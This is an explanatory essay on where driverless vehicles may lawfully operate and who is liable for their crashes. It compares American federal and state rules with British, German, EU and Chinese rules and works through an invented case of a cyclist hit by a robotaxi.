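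## Where may a vehicle without a driver lawfully operate?

A driverless vehicle may need three permissions, often from different authorities: one for its design, one to use the road with nobody driving, and one to carry paying passengers. No major country grants all three everywhere. The United States leaves most of the decision to states, and Germany approves one operating area at a time.

### How road law came to assume a driver

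Two treaties let people drive across borders under similar rules. Article 8 of the Geneva Convention on Road Traffic (1949) requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (1968) has much the same rule. The rule restricted little at the time, because no vehicle could travel usefully without a driver.

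Countries in the Vienna Convention have loosened its rule on drivers twice. An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed systems that steer or brake if they met United Nations vehicle rules or if the driver could override them, but the vehicle still needed a driver. A second amendment, in force since 14 July 2022, added Article 34 *bis*, which treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical rules and its law on operation. The article applies only within that country's territory, so permission for a car to drive itself in Germany does not extend to France.

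The United States belongs to the Geneva Convention, which has no equivalent article, but not to the Vienna Convention. In 2012 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that automated vehicles were probably legal in the United States anyway, partly because a human who could intervene would probably satisfy the treaty. That argument is weaker for a strongly autonomous vehicle, in which nobody can intervene in time, but the treaty has not stopped any American driverless service.

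Vehicle standards have caused more trouble. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged that many American standards suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s, and it has studied how 81 standards apply to driverless designs. The standards do not directly require a steering wheel. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said they contain only "indirect references" to one (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Cannon confirmed with the agency that they do not require an accelerator pedal either (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*, 2026). But the brake standard requires a foot pedal, and other standards require mirrors and windscreen wipers.

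Some truck rules also depend on a human driver. When a truck breaks down, federal law requires its driver to place warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which a truck with no one aboard cannot do. Regulators refused in 2024 to let flashing lights on the cab replace the triangles, but allowed it in October 2025 under a temporary waiver.

### Two American cars without pedals

American carmakers do not need government approval before selling a new model. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, not how software drives. A Waymo with ordinary controls therefore needs no federal approval to drive itself.

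In 2016 NHTSA told Google that the agency could treat software as the "driver" under several standards, but could not use interpretation to remove the requirement that brakes have a foot control. For a car without one, Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule.

Zoox nevertheless certified its robotaxi. After inspecting two vehicles, NHTSA reported several apparent violations in December 2024. Zoox maintained that it had acted in good faith on "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but applied for an exemption in June 2025. Two months later the agency let Zoox demonstrate the cars but not charge for rides, provided that the company removed or covered every statement that they met all the standards.

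A commercial exemption took another year. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the rules, and the public could comment before NHTSA decided. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, covers parts of eight standards, and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates, and keep its remote staff in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA can widen or narrow what the cars may do through "Operational Authorizations", and can withdraw the exemption if it finds major safety problems.

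Tesla took the route that had failed for Zoox and certified that its Cybercabs met every applicable standard. It began using a few of them commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to find out how far Tesla had relied on deciding that some standards did not apply (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but Rivers (2026) found in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of the reply contains no information.

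One argument for Tesla's reading is that a mirror, which exists to show a driver the road behind, serves no purpose in a car that nobody can drive. But this is an argument for changing the rule, and it is hard to apply to a standard that names a foot control. Tesla may have better arguments in the answers it has kept private. For now, the company that accepted the agency's reading must meet public conditions and a limit on the number of vehicles, while Tesla, which disputed that reading, had more than a thousand Cybercabs registered in Texas by December.

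The dispute may soon matter less. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that humans cannot drive, one of several such proposals. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once all the changes are complete. In October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights for driverless vehicles. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, thought these rules suited Tesla especially well.

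The brake proposal keeps the existing limits on stopping distance. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), testers would measure the distance from the moment the computer sends the braking command, instead of when a foot presses the pedal. This fairly adapts the old test, but a car could pass and still hit a pedestrian because its software never sent the command.

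### The missing federal test of driving

NHTSA is working on standards for driving behaviour, with pass-or-fail tests for manufacturers. Morrison wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That looks optimistic, since the consortium NHTSA is funding to gather the data has a three-year programme, announced in July 2026.

An earlier plan would have produced some oversight sooner. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme. Companies would share data and undergo independent assessment, and could receive exemptions in return. NHTSA withdrew the plan in June 2026 because few companies were likely to join. Manufacturers had complained that the burden of reporting would outweigh the benefits of taking part. The National Safety Council, a charity, wanted to make the programme compulsory. Compulsion seems the better response to low interest, because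 a company whose cars keep their steering wheels needs no exemption and has little reason to volunteer.

Until the new standards are in place, NHTSA regulates driving mainly through recalls and investigations after something has gone wrong. Any check on the software before a vehicle carries passengers has to come from a state.

### California, Texas and the states that want a driver

California requires the most paperwork of the states with large robotaxi services. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The company has to describe the car's operational design domain, show that the car won't drive itself outside that domain, and give police a plan for dealing with the vehicle. To charge passengers, it also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. InsideEVs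 reported that Zoox still needed both state permits for paid rides after receiving its federal exemption. Either agency can suspend a permit it has issued, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can also restrict one, as it did when it barred Waymo from the freeways.

Texas began at the other extreme, with a 2017 law that allowed driverless cars without a special permit and barred cities from regulating them. A newer law requires commercial operators to get state authorisation. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covered it in June, after one Waymo in Houston had tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another had driven into floodwater. The operator certifies that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, reach a minimal risk condition and comply with federal vehicle standards. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation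 if the vehicles endanger the public, but it doesn't test their driving before authorising them. Tesla's permission in Texas therefore depends partly on the federal certification that NHTSA is auditing.

New York still requires a person behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow limited services outside New York City, but dropped the idea the following month for lack of support in the legislature. Washington, D.C., has allowed testing with a human on board, but a bill to permit deployment failed in a council committee in November, according to *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins, 2026).

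The cities with the most robotaxis have the least say over them. San Francisco cannot block a permit that California has granted, so its officials took their complaints to Congress in July. They supported a bill from Kevin Mullin, a local congressman, to set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

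Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would instead create federal rules for driverless vehicles and limit what states and cities may require. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the subject, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had helped introduce it, withdrew her support. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reported that a separate draft would raise the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000. By June the House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved a broader vehicle bill, and the House was also considering a framework for driverless trucks, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

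### Countries that approve the driving first

Britain has the most complete statute, though most of it is not yet in force. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must satisfy the transport secretary that its vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The company then becomes the authorised self-driving entity and remains responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journeys. A passenger service also needs a permit, which requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority if the service resembles a taxi. London can therefore refuse such a service, a power San Francisco lacks.

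The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. British law already uses almost the same phrase to define careless driving. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, but crash counts can't show whether a car meets it, so the authorities will probably have to compare the car's responses with a model of a careful and competent driver. The government planned small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027.

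Germany has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas since July 2021. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle's operating permit, and state authorities approve the area where it will run. The Road Traffic Act also requires a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. For example, the car might stop behind a fallen branch and propose crossing a solid line, which the supervisor could approve.

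The supervisor in German law resembles a Waymo remote agent more than a driver. The law does not require continuous monitoring or remote steering, and if the connection fails, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A strongly autonomous car can therefore comply. American companies organise this work as they please, but German law makes it a named role, so an authority can check who does it and whether they are qualified.

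The European Union approves vehicle types for all its members. Its 2022 rules on fully automated driving require the manufacturer to have its safety management audited, pass tests and report problems after launch. However, they allow only small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of each type a year. At that rate, a company with one type would need almost three years to build a fleet the size of Waymo's. The European limit covers even cars with ordinary controls, while the American limit of 2,500 applies only to designs that fail a standard. In 2025, the European Commission promised to relax the European limit in stages. National law still decides where an approved vehicle may drive.

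A United Nations regulation could eventually replace some of these separate approvals. A working group agreed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. The manufacturer would have to provide a safety case, show an approval authority its safety management system, pass track and road tests, and monitor the vehicles in service. Countries that apply the regulation would recognise each other's approvals, but each could still keep driverless vehicles off its roads. Such a regulation normally takes at least six months to enter into force after a favourable vote, so it could not have governed the services running in 2026.

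China has relied on pilot programs and city permits. Under a national scheme that began in 2023, a carmaker and an operator apply together, with a city's support, to have a Level 3 or Level 4 model approved for specified roads. That year, the transport ministry also issued guidelines calling for at least one remote safety worker for every three driverless taxis. At the American wages assumed earlier for Waymo's agents, that would cost about $1.70 a mile, which would take all the revenue. Chinese wages are lower, and Pony.ai has since reported far fewer workers per car.

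The Chinese government is adding a mandatory standard for both levels, which was going through approval in July (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*). Manufacturers cannot lawfully sell a model that fails a mandatory standard, even if a city wants to try it.

| Place | Who decides before deployment | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nobody, unless the design breaks a standard | An exemption; NHTSA can also order recalls |
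| California | Two state agencies | Either permit, or part of the permitted area |
| Texas | The state, on the company's certification | The operator's authorisation |
| Britain | The transport secretary, and local taxi authorities for taxi-like services | The vehicle's authorisation, the operator's licence or the passenger permit |
| Germany | A federal authority for the vehicle, a state authority for the area | Either approval |
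| European Union | One member country's approval authority | Approval of the vehicle type |
| China | National ministries and city governments | The pilot approval or the city permit |

### Drivers' jobs

Some of the opposition is more about jobs than crashes. In December 2023 India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow driverless cars because they would put so many drivers out of work. Transport unions opposed Hochul's plan in New York, and members of the D.C. Council debated lost jobs alongside public safety before their bill failed.

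The Teamsters union nearly achieved a similar result for trucks in California. The legislature voted in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. Supporters called the human a safety measure, and that argument has some merit. A person with nothing to do for hours is a poor safeguard against a crash, but could still put out warning triangles or move the truck for a fire crew.

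*Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation (Loyola, 2025), cites a study in which driverless trucks cut costs by up to 40%, largely because they need no breaks and less labour. If savings on that scale arrive soon, many of today's drivers will not retire as truck drivers. Supporters of the technology sometimes deny this conflict with drivers' jobs, and Loyola quotes a congressman's promise that anyone who becomes a truck driver today "will have the ability to retire as a truck driver". He is more convincing where he accepts that some workers will lose heavily and suggests helping them move to other jobs.

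Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers on the same streets. If that difference held for taxi drivers who each cover 50,000 miles a year, keeping robotaxis out to protect ten of their jobs would mean about 1.5 more injury crashes a year. Professional drivers may be safer than average, which would lower the number. Even so, it would be fairer to compensate drivers than to protect their jobs by exposing road users to more injuries. Legislators who want to open a city to robotaxis could include that compensation in the bill, which might help it pass.

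### Does the law hold driverless vehicles back, or trail behind them?

The administration says a "patchwork regulatory landscape" has stifled innovation for years. Loyola makes the same complaint and adds that China is advancing much faster. Briceno (2026) reported in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* that Bob Latta, the sponsor of the SELF DRIVE Act, wants national standards to override state restrictions. If driverless cars are safer, every city that excludes them has more injuries than it would if it allowed them. Rules that differ between states are especially awkward for trucks, whose routes cross state lines.

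Rules on vehicle design have caused delays. Zoox needed more than three years after its first certification to get permission for commercial service, and General Motors never received the exemption it sought for Cruise's Origin, a shuttle without manual controls. A brake pedal seems unlikely to have protected anyone in Zoox's vehicle or the Origin.

The evidence about different state rules is much weaker. In April 2025, Loyola listed four cities with Waymo taxis. By August 2026 the taxis were in 15 cities, under the same mix of state rules. Companies expanded where the law was favorable, and their record there is the best argument for admitting them elsewhere. Driverless taxis have been delayed in New York and Washington, D.C., but legislators there refused permission openly and can change their minds.

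The opposite complaint, that the law lags behind deployment, is stronger when it is about how vehicles drive. Driverless cars were providing half a million passenger trips a week before any federal standard tested whether they could recognise a school bus or a closed lane. NHTSA asked companies to stop obstructing emergency crews only after seeing a pattern of such cases. Texas began requiring authorisation nine years after it first allowed driverless cars.

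Both complaints can be right, because they concern different rules. A legislature can stop requiring a brake pedal and still require proof of good driving. The order of the changes matters more. If Congress removed the states' powers before NHTSA had a behavioural standard, a company could deploy new software that no public authority had examined, and California could no longer close its freeways to cars that kept entering roadworks. It would be safer to replace state rules only when the national standard is ready. Companies would have to work under differing state rules until at least 2029, but Waymo's growth suggests they can manage that.

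## Who is liable when nobody is driving?

Nora is cycling home through San Francisco when an empty driverless taxi turns right across the bike lane and knocks her down. The taxi's records show that it detected her but predicted she would slow down. She breaks a leg, and her medical bills and lost wages come to $80,000. If a person had been driving, she could have claimed from that person's insurer, and a police officer could have written a ticket. If she had died, a prosecutor could have brought charges. All three normally depend on finding a driver who did something wrong.

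In this invented case, Nora will probably be compensated, because one company wrote the software, owns the taxi and runs the service, and it would rather settle than dispute her leg injury in public. If the company refuses, a claim of this size may cost more to prove than it is worth. If she had died, quite possibly no court would have convicted anyone.

### Negligence and product liability

Nora could seek compensation under two branches of American law. One is negligence, which concerns conduct. She has to show that somebody owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused her injury. Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) point out in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* that lawyers seldom argue about the duty, because the common law has long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. A human taxi driver who turned across a cyclist with right of way would clearly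 have breached that duty, and the driver's employer would have to pay, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

No employee drove this taxi, so Nora would have to find someone who was careless earlier, such as an engineer who released the software after it failed a test. But the company might show that all its engineers did their jobs properly.

Under product liability, Nora would not need to show that anyone was careless, only that the taxi was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc, makes one vehicle differ from its design. Nora's taxi ran the same software as the rest of the fleet, so she would have to argue that the design was defective. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury at an acceptable cost.

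For some cars, a safer alternative design is easy to identify. Trial Magazine, which American claimants' lawyers read, recommended this weighing of risks against costs in suits over cars sold without collision-avoidance technology, where the alternative was the same car with the technology fitted. With a neural network, there may be no faulty line of code to point to. Nora's experts would have to show that different training data or a more cautious setting would have made the taxi wait for her without making it more dangerous elsewhere. They would need the company's recordings and test results, which it will probably call trade secrets.

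Suppose this work costs $300,000. American litigants normally pay their own lawyers and experts even when they win, so Nora would spend far more than the $80,000 she recovered. A lawyer who took the case for a third of the award would earn about $27,000 and would sensibly decline it. These claims are somewhat easier in California, where since 1978, once the claimant has shown that a design caused the injury, the courts have required the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, though Nora's lawyer would still have to answer the company's experts.

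The company would also have a respectable defence. According to Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019), product liability law generally recognises that no product can be completely safe, and many states don't hold a manufacturer liable if it took reasonable care and its product met the state of the art. A company whose cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would cite that record, which might impress a jury even though it is weak evidence of whether this particular turn was safe.

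### A computer driver with a human's duties

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Philip Koopman and William Widen propose that courts judge how an automated vehicle drives rather than its software. Under a legal fiction they call the "computer driver", a court would treat the driving system as if it were a driver, and find it negligent whenever it drove with less care than is expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay the damages, since a computer has no money.

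Nora's case would then be simple. An attentive human would have let her pass, the taxi did not, and she broke her leg as a result. A video of the crash might be enough to prove this, without anyone having to explain the neural network. Product liability would remain available for more unusual cases, but *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) argues that it should not be the only remedy for everyday mishaps caused by computers instead of people.

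Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, want legislatures to classify driving software as a driver by statute. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers and decide who pays for crashes. If the law treats the software only as equipment, authority over liability could shift to the federal government. Classifying it as a driver would keep that authority with the states.

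At least one carmaker has come close to accepting that a car itself can be negligent. In December 2017, a Cruise test car with a safety driver collided with a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, in San Francisco. Nilsson sued General Motors for negligence alone, on the theory that the car itself had driven carelessly. General Motors denied fault but agreed that the car had to use reasonable care. They settled in 2018, so no court ruled on the theory.

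An employer who hires carefully and trains well still pays when a driver makes a mistake, and few people find that unjust. The standard is arguably no less fair to a company whose engineers did everything right, and a company with a safe fleet will pay less often.

I find a different objection harder to answer, because it comes from the cyclist's side.

At night, a driverless taxi's lidar may detect a cyclist whom even an attentive person would have missed. If the taxi detects her but hits her anyway because of a software error, the company is not liable under a human standard, and she must again prove a defect. A court could avoid this result by asking what a careful driver would have done with the information the computer had. It might interpret "similar circumstances" to allow this test, but writing the test into the statute would be safer.

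### Paying first and arguing afterwards

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would spare Nora most of this. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. Nora wouldn't have to prove a defect or careless driving, though the insurer could pay her less if she was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer, which leaves the expensive dispute about software to two companies that can afford it.

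The rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves. Victims of other vehicles must prove negligence in the ordinary way.

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 changes product liability by treating software as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after sale if it came from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update, which matters for cars whose software changes every few weeks.

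The directive makes proof easier in several ways:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

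The last of these seems to fit Nora's case closely, although she would still need some evidence that a defect was likely. Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, unless a country removes that defence.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. Victims can't normally rely on a directive against a private company until national law contains it. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the December 2026 deadline, so the robotaxis already on European roads remain under rules from 1985.

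German cyclists have less need of the directive because the Road Traffic Act already makes a vehicle's keeper liable for injuries it causes, without proof of fault. The Act doubles the usual limit on that liability to €10 million when an automated system was driving. The keeper's insurer pays and can then claim against the manufacturer under the directive.

| Route | What Nora has to show | Who pays her | Main weakness |
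|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | A person's carelessness caused the crash | That person or their employer | Nobody was driving |
| American product liability | A defect caused the crash | The manufacturer | Proof may cost more than the claim |
| Computer driver (proposed) | A careful human would have avoided it | The manufacturer | Crashes that only a computer could avoid |
| Britain's 2018 act | The vehicle caused it while driving itself | The insurer | Covers only recognised vehicles |
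| EU directive | A defect, or in complex cases a likely one | The manufacturer | Needs national law, and excludes older products |

Of these rules, Britain's is the best for injured people. But it gives manufacturers a reason to improve their software only if insurers make claims against them, so it works best alongside rules on evidence like Europe's.

### A notice instead of a ticket

The taxi also broke a traffic law when it turned across Nora's path. Until recently, California police had no good way to deal with such violations. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they wrote no ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", the Associated Press reported.

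Since 1 July 2026, a California officer has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a driverless car's manufacturer. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The company has 72 hours to send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 if the officer marked it for priority review because the car seemed to put someone in danger. The department can then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

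According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the rules specify no fine or other penalty for a notice and don't make clear what the department will do with one. Police don't have to send the department a copy, so it relies on each company to report its own violations. However, a company that fails to report a violation can lose its permit.

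The bill's sponsor expected that enough notices would let the department track safety and adjust permits, rather than just punish single offences (Office of Assemblymember Ting, 2024). It is too early to say whether this works. Companies began their new monthly reports only on 26 August, and their first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The department's strongest action since July was the freeway ban, which it could have imposed without any notices.

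The ban does illustrate another rule change, which may matter more. Under its 2018 regulations the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut, or limit where, when and on what types of road the cars operate.

Small fines would probably achieve less. San Francisco fines Waymo for illegal parking, and the company's tickets rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, with another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that 577 of the tickets were for one stretch of North Point Street, near Pier 39. At the average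 fine, those tickets would total about $66,000, which a company might reasonably treat as a routine business expense.

A human driver who keeps breaking the law eventually loses their licence. The nearest equivalent for a fleet would be a limit on notices per million miles, with restrictions for any company that exceeds it. California now requires companies to report their total mileage, so the department could calculate the rate, though it would have to adjust for places where police write more notices.

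From 2028, companies in California will face a larger fine of up to $10,000, imposed locally, when their vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Thirty minutes is a long delay for an ambulance, and the fine would not have applied to the Waymo that blocked one in Austin for far less time.

### The safety driver in Tempe

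If Nora dies, the nearest precedent is Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe in 2018. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, describes the moments before the car hit Elaine Herzberg at 40 mph. The car's software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was expected to intervene, but the system was not designed to alert her. Police concluded that she had probably been watching a television show on her phone.

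In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was plainly at fault, but people do her job badly because it is hard to stay alert with nothing to do. Uber had given her that job and removed both the automatic braking and any warning that might have made up for a lapse. It is hard to believe she deserved all the criminal blame, but she was the only person whose carelessness fitted an ordinary offence.

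Nobody was driving the taxi in Nora's case, so prosecutors would have to consider people less directly involved in the crash. A passenger would have had no control over the taxi. A remote agent might be guilty if their reckless advice caused the death, but nobody advised this taxi to turn. An engineer who tested the software carefully has committed no crime, even if the software later causes a death. Prosecutors would have the strongest case against an executive who knew that the taxis often turned across cyclists' paths and released the software anyway. They would have to prove what the executive knew, and a single crash seldom provides that evidence.

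Prosecutors can also charge the company. Under American law, an employee's crime can be attributed to the employer, but usually somebody in the company must have had the guilty state of mind. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 applies to the organisation as a whole, which can be convicted if a gross failure in how senior managers ran its activities caused a death. A company that ignored repeated warnings about cyclists might be convicted, but one that made an honest mistake in training a network would not be, and probably should not be.

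Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of a vehicle that may need someone to take over is immune from prosecution for how it drives itself. They can still commit an offence by failing to take over when properly asked. In a taxi with no such person, the passengers are not responsible for the driving. The government can fine the company that is responsible, or order it to correct the fault.

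The act also makes it a crime for these companies to give regulators false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This is a sensible target because prosecutors only have to show what the company knew and failed to disclose, without explaining why a neural network produced a fatal manoeuvre.

Such charges have already succeeded against Cruise. California's regulators accused the company of pausing its video of the 2023 crash before the part where the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in a deal that let it avoid trial. Nobody was charged for the dragging itself, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine did.

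### What lawsuits have cost so far

Most injury claims against driverless companies end in private settlements. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian it dragged between $8 million and $12 million. These settlements compensated people quickly but produced no court judgment that later victims could cite.

Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo in 2025 after a passenger opened the door of a stopped robotaxi into her path. She argues that the car's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists failed. A human taxi driver might have told the passenger to wait, so her case raises the question of how many of a driver's duties Waymo has taken on.

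A jury can award far more than Cruise paid. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides. The car was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, and the jury put two thirds of the blame on the human driver. About $200 million of the award against Tesla was punitive damages, meant to punish a company rather than compensate a victim.

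*Self driving cars and the chilling effect of liability law (2015)* warned that the risk of such claims might make manufacturers hesitate to sell fully self-driving cars. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If it had to pay an average of $100,000 for each, including those that other drivers caused, a rough estimate of the cost is under 7 cents a mile, or about 4% of its estimated revenue. Human drivers on the same streets would owe 38 cents a mile on the same assumption. A $10 million settlement once a year would add less than 4 cents a mile to Waymo's cost.

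By contrast, a $243 million verdict like the one against Tesla would cost a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis 87 cents for each of the 280 million miles it drives in a year. That would wipe out the profit in the earlier estimate but would not necessarily destroy the company. For a fleet of 100 cars, the same verdict would cost almost $35 a mile. Small companies therefore need insurance for rare, very large claims.

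Insurance can't cover every loss. California, like several other states, forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, and no policy can restore a permit. But these losses mostly follow from recklessness or dishonesty, which a company can avoid, and letting companies insure against them would be a bad idea.

Liability is therefore a cost for a large robotaxi company, and Waymo's growth under unsettled law is good evidence that such a company can bear it. It may deter a small company, or a carmaker that would be liable for private cars years after selling them to owners who neglect the sensors. In the United States, the more serious obstacle is the one facing Nora. A legislature could remove it by adopting either the computer driver or Britain's insurance rule, without taking any robotaxis off the road.
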